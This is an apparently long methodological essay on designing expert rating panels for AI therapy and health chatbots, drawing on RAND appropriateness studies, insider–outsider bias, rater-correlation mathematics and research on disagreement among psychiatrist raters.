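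Another argument for more items, which these simulations leave out, is that a small sample can miss rare failures. With 1,000 ratings and 100 raters per item, a developer can test only ten sessions. If a chatbot mishandles a crisis in 2 per cent of its sessions, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the ten will contain such a failure, however many experts read them. With 200 sessions, that chance falls to about 2 per cent. A developer looking for rare dangers can have one or two experts read many sessions, then send the doubtful ones to the full panel.

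### What three or five raters cannot support

Most panels that evaluate AI health advice have five members or fewer. That many can be enough to rank systems that differ greatly, but their ratings are weak evidence of the profession's views. Suppose all five therapists on a panel prefer the chatbot's replies to a colleague's. Even if the developer had drawn them at random from the profession, the 95 per cent interval for the share of therapists with that preference would run from 48 to 100 per cent. With three unanimous therapists, the lower bound would be 29 per cent. Real panels are not random samples, so the true uncertainty is larger.

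Small panels also give poor estimates of how much raters differ. If therapists' strictness follows a bell curve, its true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the figure estimated from five therapists, or from 0.5 to 6.3 times the figure estimated from three. Generalizability theory uses the variation among raters to decide how many to hire, but that variation is the least certain estimate from a pilot with few raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), for example, bases its projections for human essay graders on only two graders. A cautious developer would repeat the calculation with two or three times the estimated rater variance and check whether the planned panel is still large enough.

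The result may also depend on one person. A leave-one-rater-out check repeats the analysis without each rater in turn. Here are the average scores that five invented therapists gave two chatbots:

| Therapist | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | A's lead | A's lead without this therapist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Ben | 3.6 | 3.7 | −0.1 | 0.40 |
| Carla | 3.9 | 4.0 | −0.1 | 0.40 |
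| David | 3.4 | 3.6 | −0.2 | 0.43 |
| Erika | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | −0.05 |
| All five | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 | |

Chatbot A leads by 0.3 points, so a report that gave only the averages would name it the winner. But without Erika's scores, chatbot B is slightly ahead. That doesn't mean Erika is wrong, since she may have noticed something the others missed. Dropping her scores would be as arbitrary as letting them decide the result, so the developer should read her comments first.

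*Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* reports a stricter check, which analyses each of three raters separately. All three raters ranked the AI models in the same order on empathy, comprehensiveness and personalisation, although their averaged scores had ICCs of only about 0.45 to 0.65. Raters can agree on how to rank three models even when their scores for individual answers are unreliable. But neither check shows how people outside the panel would have rated the answers.

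### Whether a second panel would agree

The direct way to test whether a panel's ratings are reproducible is to recruit a second panel. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, did this for a method that the research organisation RAND had developed with the University of California, Los Angeles. Experts read descriptions of patients and rate from 1 to 9 whether a procedure's benefits outweigh its risks. The ratings then become criteria for judging whether hospitals perform the procedure too often or too rarely.

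Shekelle and colleagues assembled three panels for coronary revascularisation (surgery or other treatment to restore blood flow to the heart) and three for hysterectomy. Each panel had nine members from several disciplines. Specialist societies nominated experts, and the researchers drew the members at random within groups. The three panels for each procedure independently rated the same scenarios.

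| Judgement | Agreement between pairs of panels | Kappa for all three panels |
|---|---|---|
| Revascularisation inappropriate | 94 to 96 per cent | 0.52 |
| Revascularisation necessary | 92 to 93 per cent | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 70 to 88 per cent | 0.51 |

The panels agreed very well on when revascularisation was necessary but only moderately on when either procedure was inappropriate. When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the proportion of procedures classed as necessary varied by 20 per cent between panels. The proportion classed as inappropriate varied by 100 per cent, so a hospital could appear to perform about twice as many inappropriate operations under one panel's criteria as under another's. The researchers concluded that the criteria might help to compare groups of patients but should not be used alone to decide an individual's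 care.

All three panels came from the same list of nominees, which should have made them more likely to agree. Even so, nine experts per panel weren't enough to settle how much surgery was inappropriate. Anyone evaluating specialist AI with three raters has less reason to expect that a second panel would confirm the pass mark.

Few developers can afford three panels, but a developer with twelve willing therapists can randomly divide them into two groups of six and compare the groups' average scores. If the ICC for a single therapist is 0.27 and the therapists are interchangeable, the two sets of averages should correlate at about 0.7. A much lower correlation would suggest that the pilot overestimated the ICC.

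### Fields with a dozen experts

Some methods have perhaps a dozen qualified practitioners in a country, so a panel of 11 would need nearly all of them. But a panel that includes most of a field has less sampling error. If nine of twelve practitioners rate a chatbot, the uncertainty from not asking the other three is about half what it would be with nine raters from a large profession. If all twelve take part, there is no sampling error in estimating what the field currently thinks.

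But the developer may want to know what any competent practitioner would think, including those who will train in the next ten years. Twelve people who have worked together since the method began are a poor sample of that group, so it is safer to present the result as the verdict of those twelve. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) does this for its three readers of Korean essays, treating them as the panel of interest and not as a sample.

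In a small field, the same raters also appear in many studies. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) tests AI judges against expert ratings from three collections of German counselling sessions. One expert rated every session in one collection and was also one of the four who rated another. The four had long shared a rating practice, parts of which they had settled by consensus. Because the two sets of ratings share an expert, an AI judge that matches both has passed two tests that are only partly independent.

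When experts are scarce, each session may also get only one rating. In the third collection, four experts rated the same 24 sessions for helpfulness, and the ICC was 0.53 for a single expert's rating and 0.82 for the average of all four. The main ratings came from one expert per session, so 0.53 is probably the better guide to their reliability.

The experts may also recognise one another's work. Guo and colleagues had the same six specialists write the human answers and rate them, and several of the specialists were co-authors. When the raters guessed whether a person or the chatbot had written an answer, they were right 87.5 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether raters could tell which colleague had written an answer, but length was a clue, since one specialist's answers averaged 40 words and another's 191. A rater who knew the other participants had only five colleagues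 to choose from.

A rater who recognises an answer's author by its style may be kind to a friend or hard on a rival. The rater may also hesitate to give a harsh score, because the author could find out and might review the rater's next paper. Recruiting experts from abroad or from a related method would enlarge the pool, but the new raters may not be interchangeable with the old ones.

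## Mixing insiders and outsiders on one panel

Outsiders can fill empty seats when a method has few practitioners, but the better reason to invite them is that they learned from other teachers and so are less likely to make the insiders' mistakes. Averaging the two groups' ratings can reduce an error that adding more insiders would not remove. Most of the evidence on mixed panels comes from medicine, where researchers have compared the ratings of people who perform a procedure with those of people who don't.

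### How a RAND panel reaches a verdict

RAND's appropriateness method, which the parallel panels on heart treatment and hysterectomy used, dates from the 1980s. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001) explain how it works in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*. A procedure is appropriate if its expected health benefits exceed its expected harms by enough to make it worth doing, leaving cost aside. Researchers review the evidence and write a list of indications, which describe types of patient, such as one with two diseased arteries, a low surgical risk, and severe angina despite the best drug treatment. Lists have ranged from about 200 indications to more than 3,000.

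The experts, usually nine of them, rate each indication twice on a scale from 1 to 9. In the first round they work at home, without contacting each other. Then they meet for a day or two, and each sees her own ratings beside the spread of the group's. After discussing the indications they disagreed on, they rate everything again individually. Nobody presses them to agree, because the second round is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from tiredness and misunderstanding. An indication is classified as appropriate if its median rating is 7 to 9, uncertain if it is 4 to 6, and inappropriate if it is 1 to 3. If the panel disagrees badly, the indication is classified as uncertain whatever its median.

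A verdict based on the median can depend on who fills a single seat. Suppose every insider rates an indication 8 and every outsider rates it 4. With five insiders and four outsiders, the median is 8 and the procedure is classed as appropriate. If an outsider replaces one insider, the median drops to 4 and the procedure is classed as uncertain. The rule about disagreement doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when there are ratings at both ends of the scale, and 4 is not low enough to count. If the outsiders had rated the indication 3, the rule would make the procedure uncertain on either panel.

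RAND therefore tries to keep any one specialty from dominating. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* (Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual mix as five academics and four practising clinicians. RAND also includes both people who perform the procedure and people who don't, partly because no specialty sees every patient with a given problem. Many people with heart disease never reach a surgeon, so the family doctors and cardiologists who treat them know cases that the surgeon doesn't.

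### Two panels on spinal manipulation

RAND tested the effect of membership most directly in 1990 and 1991, when a mixed panel and an all-chiropractor panel rated much the same list of patients with low back pain, which chiropractors treat by manipulating the spine. The mixed panel had three chiropractors, two orthopaedists, an osteopath, an internist, a neurologist and a family doctor who had trained in manipulation. At least four of its nine members were insiders to some degree, so a panel of only outsiders might have differed more from the all-chiropractor panel.

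Dynamic Chiropractic's trade report *Chiro. Panel Rates Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation* gave the best-known figures from the comparison. It reported that the chiropractors agreed that 63 per cent of the indications "warranted manipulation", while the mixed panel found agreement on only 36 per cent. The 36 per cent was the share of indications on which the mixed panellists agreed with one another, so the figures don't show that the chiropractors approved nearly twice as many treatments. Paul Shekelle, who led the project, had explained this in a talk printed as Dynamic Chiropractic's *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low Back Pain*. After discarding the highest and lowest ratings, he counted an indication as agreed if the other seven fell within any three points of the scale. The panellists could agree that manipulation was a bad idea, and probably often did, since the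 panel classed 60 per cent of the indications as inappropriate, 33 per cent as equivocal and only 7 per cent as appropriate.

The 63 per cent is almost certainly the same statistic for the chiropractors. It can't be the share of indications they judged appropriate, because *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter and colleagues, 1995) found that both panels rated more indications inappropriate than appropriate. On this reading, nine people trained in one discipline agreed with each other far more often than nine people trained in several, as a shared framework would lead them to do.

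Coulter and colleagues also found that the chiropractors were more likely than the mixed panel to call an indication appropriate, and concluded that people who use a procedure view it more favourably than people who don't. Both panels accepted manipulation for low back pain without sciatica (pain that runs down the leg from an irritated nerve), but they disagreed about sciatica and chronic pain, where the evidence left more room for opinion.

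The gap became much larger when researchers used the ratings to judge real treatment. Shekelle and colleagues (1995), in *The Appropriateness of Chiropractic Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back-Pain*, drew ten random records from each of eight chiropractors. By the mixed panel's criteria, 38 per cent of the care was appropriate and 26 per cent inappropriate, though the abstract's conclusion gives the second figure as 19. By the chiropractors' criteria, 74 per cent was appropriate and 7 per cent inappropriate. The verdicts matched in 48 per cent of cases. If all the remaining cases were equivocal, chance would have produced about 37 per cent agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.18.

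The mixed panel approved 7 per cent of indications but 38 per cent of actual care because some indications are more common than others. Tumours, fractures and other rare dangers account for many of the listed indications, while uncomplicated recent back pain accounts for few but probably brings in many patients. Likewise, insiders and outsiders evaluating a therapy chatbot might agree on most of a varied set of test sessions and still disagree about the kind of session that patients ask for every day.

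### People who perform a procedure

Surgeons show the same tendency. In *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997) re-examined a nine-member RAND panel on surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. They separated the three vascular surgeons, who perform the operation, from the other six physicians.

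| Judgement | Indications | Three vascular surgeons | Six other physicians | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 782 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Necessity | 221 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |

The last column is the average weighted by number of raters. A reader who saw only that column could not tell that the panel contained two camps, and Herrin and colleagues warn that pooled ratings "may disguise marked underlying disagreements". The difference on necessity could matter more than its size suggests, because a RAND panel calls a procedure necessary (meaning it would be improper not to offer it) only if the median rating is at least 7, and the surgeons' average was much closer to 7.

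James Kahan worked on this study and on RAND's manual. He and other colleagues found the same pattern among 45 panellists, with those who performed a procedure rating it highest.

A survey of practising doctors helps separate the effect of performing a procedure from the effect of belonging to the specialty. Ayanian, Landrum, Normand and colleagues (1998) asked 1,058 internists, family practitioners and cardiologists when a patient should have coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, after a heart attack. For uncomplicated patients, cardiologists who did invasive procedures rated it more appropriate than cardiologists who didn't. Specialty can't explain that gap, though some cardiologists may have taken up invasive work because they already believed in it. Doctors whose hospitals offered bypass surgery and angioplasty also gave higher ratings for these patients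 than other doctors did. An outsider by training may therefore favour a method because her employer provides it.

The effect was often small. On 17 of the 20 indications, the surveyed doctors' median ratings were within one point of a nine-member expert panel's. A mixed panel is probably most useful for contested items, so a developer with few outsiders could reserve them for those items.

*A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus* (Hutchings and Raine, 2006) covered 22 studies that compared members within groups and 30 that compared whole groups. It found that practitioners tend to emphasise the appropriateness of what they perform. Specialty was the only participant characteristic with much general evidence of an effect on judgments, and differences between countries showed no clear pattern. People were also more critical of performance criteria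 that would apply to them. Therapists who help to set a chatbot's pass mark might be similarly critical of it if they expect an employer to apply it to their own sessions.

Most of this evidence compares whatever panels researchers found or assembled. Campbell, Hann and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Panel Membership and Feedback on Ratings*, describe the earlier RAND studies as observational and ran a randomised trial for that reason. The comparison between chiropractors and the mixed group used only one panel of each kind, so part of the difference could come from the particular eighteen people involved. The direction of the effect is well supported because it recurs across several procedures, but its size is much less certain.

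### Why the gap does not show who is right

The surgeons might have rated their operation 0.6 points too high, or the other physicians might have rated it 0.6 points too low because they rarely see how well patients recover. Herrin and colleagues found that the surgeons' ratings were closer to the recommendations of the vascular surgeons' own societies. Other vascular surgeons had written those recommendations, so the match could equally reflect superior knowledge or a shared framework.

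Part of the gap between insiders' and outsiders' scores may come from different comparisons rather than error. Shekelle listed as a limitation that RAND had not told the panellists what to compare manipulation with, so each used whatever he or she considered the best alternative. One might have compared it with bed rest and painkillers and another with surgery, and both could have been right. Chatbot raters can easily do the same. An insider thinking of the patients on her waiting list may ask whether the chatbot is better than nothing, while an outsider may ask whether it is as good as he would have been. A developer should give them the same comparison before treating their scores as a disagreement about the chatbot.

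A mixed panel can therefore be less accurate than a panel of insiders in a particular case. If the right average for aneurysm surgery was 5.1, the three surgeons alone were exactly right and the full panel, at 4.7, was too low. The argument for mixing is that when nobody knows which group is nearer the truth, relying on one group leaves all of that group's shared error in the result. Hutchings and Raine also preferred multi-specialty groups, but because such groups can take in a wider range of opinion, not because studies had found them more accurate.

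### What six raters are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much independent advice a group of dependent sources amounts to. Suppose n raters have errors of the same variance, V, and every pair of raters has the same error correlation, r. The variance of the error in their average is

V × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

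The average of m independent raters would have an error variance of V ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The n raters count as n independent raters when r is 0, but as only one when r is 1, however large n is. When r is between 0 and 1, m rises towards a ceiling of 1 ÷ r as n grows.

Even a modest correlation between raters' errors severely limits the benefit of adding raters. In the earlier example, therapists of the invented school shared a framework error with a variance of 0.5 and had individual errors with a variance of 1.5. The framework error makes up a quarter of each therapist's total error variance, so r is 0.25. Six therapists are equivalent to 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.25) = 2.67 independent raters, and no number of therapists is equivalent to more than four. The error variance of the panel's average is 0.5 + 1.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75 with six therapists and approaches 0.50 as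 more are added.

If three of the six therapists instead come from a second school, whose framework error is just as large but unrelated to the first school's, each group of three has an error variance of 0.5 + 1.5 ÷ 3 = 1.0. Averaging the two groups reduces the variance to (1.0 + 1.0) ÷ 4 = 0.50, the same as for an unlimited number of therapists from one school.

The next table gives other ways of filling six seats. The ICC is the value a researcher would expect to calculate for the panel's average score, and the quality being measured has a variance of 1.

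| Panel | Error variance | Correlation with quality | ICC of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six from one school | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Five and one | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Four and two | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Three and three | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Two from each of three schools | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The first outsider provides more than half the improvement that three would, so a developer who can find only one should still include that person. The last two columns show that as the panel becomes more diverse, its scores follow quality more closely but its ICC falls. A developer who chose the panel with the highest agreement would get the one whose scores follow quality least closely. So 63 per cent agreement among chiropractors is no reason to prefer them to a mixed panel with 36 per cent.

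The gain comes from the lower correlation between raters. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, cites Hogarth's result that it is better to add someone who lowers a group's average correlation than simply to add the most accurate person left. The paper also quotes correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts. These are not suitable values for r, because they include the experts' shared recognition of the truth, while r covers only their errors. Using such a figure in the formula would wrongly make nine doctors count as about 1.3.

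### When the calculation fails

The two-school result depends heavily on the schools' framework errors being unrelated. If those errors have correlation c, the mixed panel's error variance is 0.25 + 0.25 × (1 + c). With c at 0.5 it is 0.625, so half the advantage is gone, and with c at 1 it is 0.75, the same as for six insiders. Therapists from two schools can disagree about homework and still both be impressed by long, warm, well-organised replies. They may have learned from the same studies, passed the same licensing examination and worked in the same clinics, so belonging to different schools doesn't establish that their errors are unrelated. Someone with a more different background, such as a psychiatric nurse or a former patient, may be a better source of unrelated errors than a therapist from a closely related school.

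If one school rewards structure and the other distrusts it, their errors are negatively correlated and partly cancel, so the mixed panel does even better than the table indicates.

Discussion can also make panellists' errors more alike. In RAND's mixed panel on spinal manipulation, agreement rose from 12 per cent of indications in the first round to 36 per cent in the second, and disagreement fell from 37 per cent to 12. The panellists changed some of the indications between rounds, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Much of the change may have come from clearing up misunderstandings. But if the outsiders deferred to the chiropractors, or the chiropractors to the orthopaedists, the second round contained fewer independent opinions than the first. If raters meet, the developer should keep their first-round scores and check which group changed its ratings.

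Mixing also reduces a constant bias without eliminating it. If every insider adds a point to each session's score and outsiders add nothing, the average score from a panel with three of each is still half a point too high. A larger panel with the same mix has the same bias.

The calculation applies to ratings of benefit, not fidelity. The insiders' shared standard is the right one for judging fidelity, so the average of six insiders' ratings would have an error variance of only 1.5 ÷ 6 = 0.25. Replacing three insiders with therapists from the other school would raise it to 0.50, because half of the average would then reflect a standard that the chatbot was never meant to follow.

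### Quotas, weights and divided roles

A quota sets the panel's makeup before anyone sees a score. Davies, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A minimum data set*, used quotas in AO Spine RECODE-DCM, an international project to decide what every trial of a spinal cord disorder in the neck should measure. Spinal surgeons could hold no more than half the places on its panel. At least a fifth had to go to people with lived experience of the disorder, and at least half to people from outside the project's steering committee. Members also declared their conflicts of interest. Surgery is the only established treatment for the disorder, so a panel recruited through professional contacts might have been mostly surgeons.

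A cap of half is a weak limit if the panel takes a simple vote, because the surgeons need only one ally for a majority. The project had a stronger rule for its earlier survey, in which surgeons, other health professionals, and patients with their supporters rated possible outcomes from 1 to 9. An outcome normally went through if at least 70 per cent of one group rated it 7 or higher, no more than 15 per cent of that group rated it 3 or lower, and at least half of every other group also rated it 7 or higher. This kept a large group from outvoting a small one. However, any group could carry an outcome by itself if 90 per cent of its members rated it 7 or higher. Between rounds, participants saw each group's results separately.

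Percentage thresholds like these suit surveys with many participants. With three raters per school, a 70 per cent threshold requires all three to agree, so one unusual rater can block a result.

Another way to stop a large group from outweighing a small one is to average the ratings within each school, then give the schools equal weight. Suppose nine insiders and three outsiders rate a chatbot, with the same error variances as before. The error variance of the result is 0.44 if every rater counts equally and 0.42 if each school does. The difference is slight, but weighting the schools equally also keeps the result from depending on how many insiders answered the invitation.

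Giving the two groups equal weight requires enough people in each. With eleven insiders and one outsider, the outsider's individual error gets half the weight, and the variance rises to 0.66, compared with 0.63 for twelve insiders alone. Counting every rater equally would give 0.55, so a lone outsider's rating should count the same as any other.

Giving each school equal weight also requires someone to decide what counts as a school. If the invented institute splits in two over whether homework should be written or spoken, its followers get two votes to the outsiders' one, although their errors are as closely related as before. Developers should draw the lines between schools where they expect frameworks to differ, and do so before they see the scores. The next section covers the harder question of whether an average across schools means anything when the schools want different things from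 a session.

Giving each group the question it is better placed to answer avoids some of these difficulties. Insiders judge whether the chatbot followed the method, and outsiders judge whether the session was likely to help the patient. Davies and colleagues divided the work similarly on a small scale. Patients and their supporters rated which outcomes mattered, but only professionals rated the technical data researchers need to interpret a trial.

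The invented school's chatbot would then have two panels and two published scores. A session might score 5 out of 6 for fidelity and 3 for benefit, and the developer could see that the chatbot had set homework correctly for a patient who was too unwell to do it.

The division has drawbacks. The error variance on benefit is 0.75 with six outsiders from a single rival school, the same as with six insiders, so the outsiders should come from several places. Insiders also often know things about benefit that outsiders don't. Li found that the expertise of closely related grant reviewers roughly offset their bias, which is a reason to let insiders rate benefit as well, provided the developer reports their scores separately.

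### A company that sells expert panels

Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models on politically sensitive topics, describes how it builds its panels in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026). It says the panels "span the relevant axes of professional and intellectual diversity". Candidates first work through practice cases, some of them ambiguous. The company says these cases test how thoroughly candidates reason, not whether they reach the company's answers. If so, they avoid the main fault of the entry tests that require agreement with a supervisor.

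Senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, explain in interviews how they judge a set of AI answers. A small internal group turns the interviews into written standards. A second group of experts, mostly different people, uses the standards to label a collection of answers, and the company builds an automatic judge to reproduce those labels. When experts have a deep but reasonable disagreement about a case, a larger group considers it and takes a majority vote if it can't agree either.

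In *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, Forum AI says it wants different kinds of expert as well as different opinions. For a story about a disputed military strike, it might combine a former policymaker who understands official signals, a journalist who can tell first-hand reporting from repetition, and an academic who knows the history. It also warns that a "perfectly balanced nose count" can get in the way of finding independent thinkers. This criticism of quotas is fair, because two members of opposing parties who learned about a conflict from the same briefings may share more errors than two members of one party who reported on it from different countries.

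All of this comes from Forum AI's description of its own product. Its figures show that experts can apply its standards fairly consistently. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83 and 0.69 for two experts who judged the sources in AI-written news, and 0.72 for experts who judged neutrality. The figures don't show what the panel's diversity contributed. To find out, Forum AI would have to have a narrower panel judge the same answers and compare the results, as RAND did with the chiropractors. High agreement could even mean that the experts had set aside their separate frameworks and applied one written by the company's internal group.

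Two features of Forum AI's approach would need to change for a specialist method. The first is the majority vote, which lets whichever school has more members in the larger group decide the verdict, and which omits any dissent from the label that trains the automatic judge. The second is the reliance on experts with public reputations, since they have more to lose by giving in to a client. That may protect against pressure from a developer, but in a small field, the people with the greatest reputations often earned them by inventing or defending the method, so choosing experts by reputation would favor advocates.

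### Whether outsiders can judge what they do not practise

Insiders can reasonably object that outsiders on a mixed panel may misjudge the method. A therapist who has never used it may mark down a deliberate silence as a lapse, or praise a reassuring remark that the method forbids for good reason. If outsiders' scores are mostly mistakes, adding outsiders should make the panel worse.

How bad the outsiders' judgement can be before they make the panel worse depends on what kind of mistakes they make. If they are merely erratic, a panel of three insiders and three outsiders does better than six insiders until the outsiders' individual error variance reaches 4.5, three times the insiders' 1.5. If the school can supply only three raters, the mixed panel should instead be compared with those three alone, whose average has an error variance of 1.0. Adding three outsiders then improves the result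 as long as their individual variance is below 7.5, five times the insiders'.

Outsiders do more damage when they fail to notice differences in quality. The calculations so far assume that every rater's score rises by one point, on average, when a session is really one point better. Suppose instead that the outsiders' scores rise by less, while everyone's errors stay the same size. If they rise by less than about 0.63 points, the mixed panel's scores follow quality less closely than those of six insiders. If the outsiders see no difference at all, the correlation between the mixed panel's scores and quality drops from 0.76 to 0.58. The objection is therefore correct for technical questions that outsiders can barely judge, such as whether the chatbot chose the right exercise for a rare phobia.

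Background reading can raise outsiders' sensitivity without turning them into insiders. RAND sent every member of the mixed panel the same 32-page review of the evidence on manipulation, including 21 controlled trials, along with definitions of the terms. An outsider who has read why the method uses silence is less likely to mistake the silence for a lapse, but can still doubt that it helps.

The cardiologists in the study by Ayanian and colleagues who did no invasive procedures are a good model for choosing outsiders, because they treated the same disease as the other cardiologists and differed only in not doing the procedures. For the therapy chatbot, the nearest equivalents are therapists from other schools who treat depression every week. They might not recognise when a session's agenda has been set well, but they know what a patient sounds like when a session is going wrong.

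## Telling random disagreement from a clash of schools

When two therapists give the same session different scores, one of them may have made a mistake, or both may have scored it correctly by different standards. Averaging reduces the effect of mistakes, but if the therapists want different things from a session, it produces a score that neither would defend.

### From unreliable raters to differing perspectives

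Statisticians first treated disagreement as error. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that assumes every item has one unobserved true label. It estimates those labels and each rater's error rate together, giving less weight to raters who often depart from the estimated labels. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on disagreement in language data, traces many later methods back to this one. Methods of this kind cannot represent an item with two right answers.

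Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged the assumption in 2013 with CrowdTruth, which collects labels from online workers and treats their disagreement as information. In *CrowdTruth 2.0*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) looked for ambiguity in the workers, the items and the available labels. A worker's quality score depends on how well she agrees with the other workers and with their combined label. A disagreement lowers the score less if the item is ambiguous, as *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) explains. There was some evidence for this approach. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) cites a study in which workers labelled parts of speech, and most of their disagreements were over cases that linguistic theory also leaves open.

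CrowdTruth works better for ambiguous items than for small schools. If five therapists of the invented school and one outsider score a set of sessions, most sessions will have five similar scores and one that differs. Those sessions will look fairly clear, so the outsider's quality score will fall even if she is right.

In the 2020s, researchers began to use the term "human label variation", which doesn't imply that anyone made a mistake. In 2023, Cabitza, Campagner and Basile set out a broader programme called perspectivism, in which systems learn from people's differing labels without first merging them into one standard. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) applies the idea to experts who classify bone marrow cells and disagree often enough to change some diagnoses. It draws on Ludwik Fleck's 1935 account of "thought collectives", communities of practice with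 their own implicit standards and instruments, and a school of therapy fits that description well.

Perspectivism was an established approach by 2026, and its supporters had become more careful about what they attributed disagreement to. Xu and Jurgens describe a shift from predicting one agreed label to predicting the labels of individuals, groups and populations. They also cite a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which people labelling text gave inconsistent answers about 25 per cent of the time, and they warn that a dataset's disagreements may mix perspective with confusion and fatigue. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not assume in advance that variation is either signal or noise. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), on how people judge the link between two sentences, uses the cues behind each label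 to estimate how much of the variation is error.

Some medical evaluations now keep their experts' disagreements too. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists independently labelled 50 lung cancer cases and wrote out their reasoning for each. The researchers left disagreements unresolved to see where clinical reasoning diverges. They had deliberately chosen many hard cases, so the oncologists' rate of disagreement is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary cases.

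### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The strongest claim that experts disagree on principle comes from Jafari and colleagues, whose three psychiatrists still agreed poorly after training together. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users that varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. They collected 360 replies, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, covering ten risks such as supporting suicidal thoughts or going along with a delusion.

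The psychiatrists first held a 90-minute calibration session, where they went through the scales, scored practice examples and discussed where they differed. Each then independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. This produced 8,640 ratings. The table gives the single-rater ICC and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
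|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

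Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC only to between 0.223 and 0.556. Rater A scored higher than Rater C in 52 per cent of comparisons and lower in 15 per cent. The gap was widest on the boundaries factor, which covers how clearly a reply explains the AI's limits and when to seek professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92 per cent) a 2 on this factor.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about the most serious risks. Their scores differed from the group mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.56 for delusions, compared with 0.46 for replies that might punish behaviour related to attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points (95 per cent interval 0.02 to 0.26).

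After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three orientations. Rater A put safety first and checked whether each reply could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure if it drove the person away. Rater C stressed culture and context. On boundaries, Rater C gave a high score only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

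Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists' disagreement is principled. They argue that each psychiatrist applied a coherent clinical philosophy, so more training or more raters would not remove the differences, and averaging would produce scores that match nobody's judgment.

### Whether the disagreement was principled

The psychiatrists almost certainly differed systematically, since careless mistakes would not make one of them give 92 per cent of replies the same score on boundaries. It is much less certain that the differences came from three schools of thought, because each school had only one representative. Rater C averaged 1.69 points below Rater A on boundaries, and that gap could come entirely from Rater C's culturally informed approach to psychiatry or entirely from Rater C's personal habits. If a second psychiatrist with the same approach had mostly given 4s, the explanation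 by school would look wrong.

The three psychiatrists also described their own approaches in fairly similar terms. All of them reported a biopsychosocial orientation, which looks for biological, psychological and social causes together, and all practised CBT. Only Rater C added a cultural orientation. The researchers identified the other orientations from interviews held after the scoring, by searching the transcripts for explanations of the patterns in the scores. A thoughtful psychiatrist can usually give a reason for a score, whether or not that reason produced it. No psychiatrist scored the same reply twice, so the study also can't show how often each would have disagreed with their own earlier score.

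The wording of the boundaries scale may explain part of the largest gap. A 2 means "no disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where needed. A reply that advises the user to see a doctor and offers no diagnosis, but never mentions that it comes from an AI, meets half of each description. Rater C seems to have based their scores on the missing disclaimer, and Rater A on the rest. Separate questions about the disclaimer, the overstepping and the referral might have shown that they agreed about what the reply contained. They would probably still have disagreed about how much a disclaimer matters, and that disagreement is the study's best evidence of a real difference in standards.

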